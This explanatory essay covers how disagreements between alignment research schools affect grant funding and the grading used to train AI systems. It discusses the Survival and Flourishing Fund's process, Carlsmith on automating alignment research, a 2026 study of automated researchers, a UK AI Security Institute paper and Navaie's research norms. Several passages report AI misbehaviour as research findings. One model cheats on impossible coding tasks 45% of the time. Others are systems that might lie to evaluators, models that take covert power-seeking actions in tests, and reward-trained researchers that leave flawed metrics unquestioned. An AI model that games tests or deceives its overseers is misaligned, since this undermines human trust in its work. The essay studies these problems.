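The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a process for allocating grants when its evaluators disagree. Several evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, study the applications and discuss them. Each then estimates how much good an extra dollar given to each applicant would do at different levels of funding. Software uses these estimates to simulate how each recommender would spend a share of the budget. The donor decides how much influence each recommender has and makes the final decision. The fund designed the process to favour applicants that excite at least one recommender over applicants that everyone mildly likes.

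Suppose three recommenders give one project 9, 2 and 2 out of ten, and another 5, 5 and 5. A committee that averages the scores prefers the second, 5 to 4.3. Under the fund's approach, the first recommender can spend a share of the money on the first project without persuading the others. Open Philanthropy's committee, which set MIRI's 2019 grant by combining its members' judgements, protected minority views less.

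This approach suits projects whose worst outcome is wasted money. If the two low scores mean that the project is dangerous, a single enthusiast should not be able to fund it. It also cannot correct for a one-sided choice of recommenders. If all of them belong to the prosaic school, the software will spread the money across prosaic projects. The donor has to decide which views to represent and how much weight to give each, without having to judge which is right.

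### How a grader's school enters training

Training can remove minority views that a funder would preserve. Suppose a company training an AI system to propose alignment research asks ten graders to compare a planned experiment with a planned theorem. Seven prosaic researchers prefer the experiment and three agent foundations researchers prefer the theorem. In RLHF, developers usually train a second model to predict such preferences and use its predictions as scores. The experiment gets the higher score, so a system trained to maximise the score will propose experiments every time.

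A funder with the same ten advisers could have given the theorem 30% of the money. Developers usually limit how far training can move a model, which preserves some variety, but training still favours the majority's preference. If the company later uses the trained system to grade other research, the original graders' preferences will influence the grading of work they never saw.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith discusses building AI that does alignment research as well as the top human experts. He asks who decides what counts as top-expert work, since human researchers disagree about which existing work is good. He quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that effective altruists had argued for ten years about whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky considered both men honest, and expected AI systems that might be lying to be even harder to judge.

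Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. Evidence about the process can show whether a researcher is trying to mislead us. But Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed even though both were trying to get the answer right, so knowing that an AI system is equally sincere would not show which school's assumptions it should use.

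### Numbers, experiments and arguments

How much this matters depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith divides research into three broad kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, researchers try to improve a precise measurement, such as how often a model gives in to a user's mistaken opinion. In normal science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret its results, but they can test their interpretations with more experiments or check them by formal methods such as proof. (Carlsmith uses "normal science" more loosely than Kuhn, because he doesn't require a shared paradigm.) In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods can settle the question by the time people need to evaluate the work, so people have to rely on thinking and arguing.

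Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much weaker one with conceptual research such as philosophy and futurism. He classes the auditing game with a hidden goal as empirical alignment research, and the formal work on logical uncertainty as conceptual research. The second classification fits the dispute over MIRI's papers, whose reviewers could check the proofs but not settle their relevance.

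The division does not match the one between schools. Carlsmith also counts Google DeepMind's overall plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, as conceptual research, though it belongs to the prosaic school. A prosaic team can measure whether a training method reduces cheating, but its belief that such results will hold for much stronger systems is as hard to check as MIRI's belief in its definitions.

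Carlsmith wants to automate empirical research first and then use it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach the same results.

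One reader objected that normal science already depends on conceptual work. The reader wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, and found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both numbers. In the reader's account, the shorter time measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between two cells, and the experimenters had assumed it was reabsorbed when most of it drifted away. Finding the mistake required asking whether the experiment measured what the experimenters thought it did.

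This is still normal science on Carlsmith's definition, because others can test the explanation once someone proposes it. The definition concerns how people evaluate an idea, not how much thought it took to produce. But the reader replied, reasonably, that people can often check an AI system's claim that an analysis is missing something, but usually can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Sparse autoencoder researchers spent much of 2024 improving a score whose meaning they later doubted. An AI system trained to improve that score would not have been rewarded for raising the doubt.

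### Automated researchers with benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well AI systems do alignment research when they have numerical scores to improve. They built automated researchers from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each method for about half an hour on a single chip and shared their results.

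Three to five public benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

$$\text{fraction closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7, for example, closes half the gap. They combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

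On all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it. This is good evidence that the automated researchers had changed the models' behaviour and not merely learned the tests.

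The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it performed, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

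They also found that automated researchers did no better when they started from a human idea. This doesn't show that people are unnecessary for choosing research directions, because people had already chosen the ten problems and the benchmarks, and the human ideas were only different ways to improve the same scores. A theorem about correctable agents would have scored nothing unless it led to a better training method for one of these models.

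Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks could not show whether the improvements would survive long further training on other tasks, and could not be used to grade work on a failure that has no benchmark yet. The power-seeking benchmarks measured whether a small model took harmful or covert actions in test scenarios, which does not address Soares's worry about systems with real power.

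The automated researchers also tended to settle on the methods that dominated the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They sometimes switched when another method worked better. But systems that learn what to try from published work will probably give more attention to the schools that publish most, even if nobody intends it.

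Chen and colleagues tested one remedy on two of the problems by accepting only methods that another language model judged sufficiently new. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but in the open-ended conversations the new method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. A funder or company could use a similar rule to encourage variety, but a method can be new within one school without using another school's ideas.

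### Tasks that people grade badly

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines the work that such benchmarks leave out. It argues that AI systems could produce convincing but badly mistaken safety research even without trying to deceive anyone. This could happen on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. People are good at recognising a bus in a photograph without a precise standard, but they are much less reliable at judging what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one.

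Bowkis and colleagues count choosing between research directions as one of these tasks. This means deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole covers enough possibilities. They expect people to keep this job for some time, and compare the role people will have later to that of a funding body reviewing the results of its grants. But they expect AI systems to propose more and more of the directions that people choose from.

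Training on human approval can make mistakes harder to find. Suppose a system makes 20 serious mistakes in every 100 papers, and its graders notice 15. If training removes those 15, the papers are better, but the graders now find nothing wrong and may conclude that no mistakes remain. If all the graders belong to one school, the remaining mistakes are likely to include assumptions that the school takes for granted.

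Bowkis and colleagues point out that even sound papers can mislead if people combine them badly. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own aims, but that all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% suspicion that the system has secret aims. If it doesn't, every paper will be reassuring, and if it does, each paper has a 50% chance of being reassuring anyway. Ten reassuring papers then reduce the suspicion to about 0.01%, provided the papers are independent. But suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false and that, in that case, all ten papers would be reassuring whatever the truth. The suspicion then falls only to about 0.56%:

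$$\frac{0.1\,(0.95\times 0.5^{10}+0.05)}{0.1\,(0.95\times 0.5^{10}+0.05)+0.9}\approx 0.0056$$

That is about fifty times as high. A thousand more papers from the same school would barely reduce it, while one paper that did not depend on the theory could reduce it more. So a company has reason to seek evidence from a rival school even when its own school's research looks excellent.

A common proposal for grading difficult work is to break it into smaller questions that people can answer more reliably. Bowkis and colleagues doubt this will be enough. One of the smaller questions might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to real models, and experts would disagree about that too. A prosaic grader and an agent foundations grader could agree on every other question and still reach opposite conclusions.

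Their case rests mainly on argument, and they have not run a full automated research programme to see what goes wrong. They cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Because people can catch most such cheating today, the test supports their claim that models make serious errors more strongly than their claim that reviewers will miss them. They suggest testing AI systems on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ends. Like Carlsmith's string theory experiment, this would show whether a system can reach an answer that people already know, but nobody yet knows the answer to the main dispute between the alignment schools.

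### A code for research claims

Graders who disagree about which research is valuable might still agree on how researchers should support their claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie, sets out eight principles, including full reporting of failures, independent checks and an explicit record of what remains uncertain. For each principle, a reviewer gives a paper 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if the paper meets a stated threshold, choosing the lower score when in doubt. Navaie asks much less of early conceptual work than of claims that a company will use to justify releasing a system.

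In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers himself. Nine discussed their limitations in some depth, but none reported an independent check of its main claim. A funder could act on that finding whichever alignment programme it favours, for instance by paying other teams to try to refute important results.

Navaie then used the scoring system on eight influential papers. A second person scored three of them, which gave 24 pairs of scores. The two agreed exactly on 83% of the pairs. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and counts large differences more heavily, was 0.79, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With only three papers, the kappa is very uncertain, as Navaie acknowledges. It suggests that two people can apply the scoring system in similar ways, but neither a paper's score nor the agreement between scorers shows that the research is good.

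The eight papers covered RLHF, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, interpretability and robustness to hostile inputs. None came from agent foundations, where the code may work less well. As Navaie states one of the principles, a formal proof can support a claim, but the detailed scoring instructions for that principle call for metrics, baselines and a robustness check. A reviewer who followed them literally could mark down a correct theorem for having no baseline. Navaie could easily add an instruction for proofs, but the omission shows why a rival school should test a scoring system before a funder adopts it.

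The code mainly measures how well researchers document and check their claims. A team could share all its data, invite others to attack its results and report every failure, and still be working on the wrong problem. Navaie accepts that high scores may not reflect research quality, and proposes checking whether high-scoring papers hold up better later, which would be a useful test of whether they are reliable but wouldn't show whether they address the right problem.

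Navaie's emphasis on the worst case is also open to dispute. He holds that people should presume any chance of catastrophic failure to be unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. This is reasonable when a failure would be irreversible, but ranking methods by their worst case can give a different order from ranking them by average risk. Suppose advanced AI might develop in ten equally likely ways. Method X leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe in nine of them and a 10% risk in the tenth, while method Y leaves a 5% risk in all ten. X has the lower average risk, 1.9% against 5%, but Y is better in the worst case. A reviewer could understand this evidence correctly and still prefer X. The schools may also disagree about what the worst case includes, since Soares would count situations that nobody can safely test.

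### One grade, several grades or fewer grades

A funder or AI company also has to decide what to do with grades from rival schools. In this invented example, each school gives three proposals a mark out of ten.

| Proposal | Agent foundations grade | Prosaic grade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem about correctable agents | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| A new training method | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| A tool for comparing existing methods | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |

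The simplest option is to average the schools' grades into one, which funders and AI training can use directly. Here the average favours the tool, which neither school would have chosen first. The tool may be a good compromise, but a system trained on many such averages would learn to avoid ideas that one school loves and another dislikes. The average also means little unless a 9 from one school is equivalent to a 9 from another. Scoring needs this kind of comparison to escape Arrow's theorem.

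If each school grades research separately, funders can see where the schools disagree. A funder might see that one school strongly supports a theorem and divide its budget accordingly. A company could train an AI system to predict each school's assessment of a proposal, and check the predictions against real reviews without knowing which school is right. But each school has an incentive to grade its own work generously, and a school that splits in two might claim a second vote. A system trained to win each school's approval might also repeat that school's mistakes more persuasively than its members do.

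The third option is to grade only what the schools agree on, such as whether a proof is valid, whether another team can repeat an experiment or whether a prediction came true. These grades are the safest to use in training, because rival schools have no reason to dispute them. But training only on these grades would push an AI system towards work that people can check quickly. Prosaic alignment has far more of this work than agent foundations does, so a company could use only neutral grades and still produce a system that mostly does prosaic research.

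A company could reduce this effect by separating the choice of problems from the grading of answers. It could reserve a share of the training tasks for each school, let that school set the problems, and reward only what all the schools can check. An agent foundations researcher might ask for a proof or a counterexample to a proposed definition, while a prosaic researcher might ask for a method that reduces cheating on an unseen test. The company would still have to choose the shares, much as a funder chooses how many teams to support. For questions that no shared check can answer, such as whether a new definition of agency is right, the company could record each school's grade separately and leave those grades out of training.
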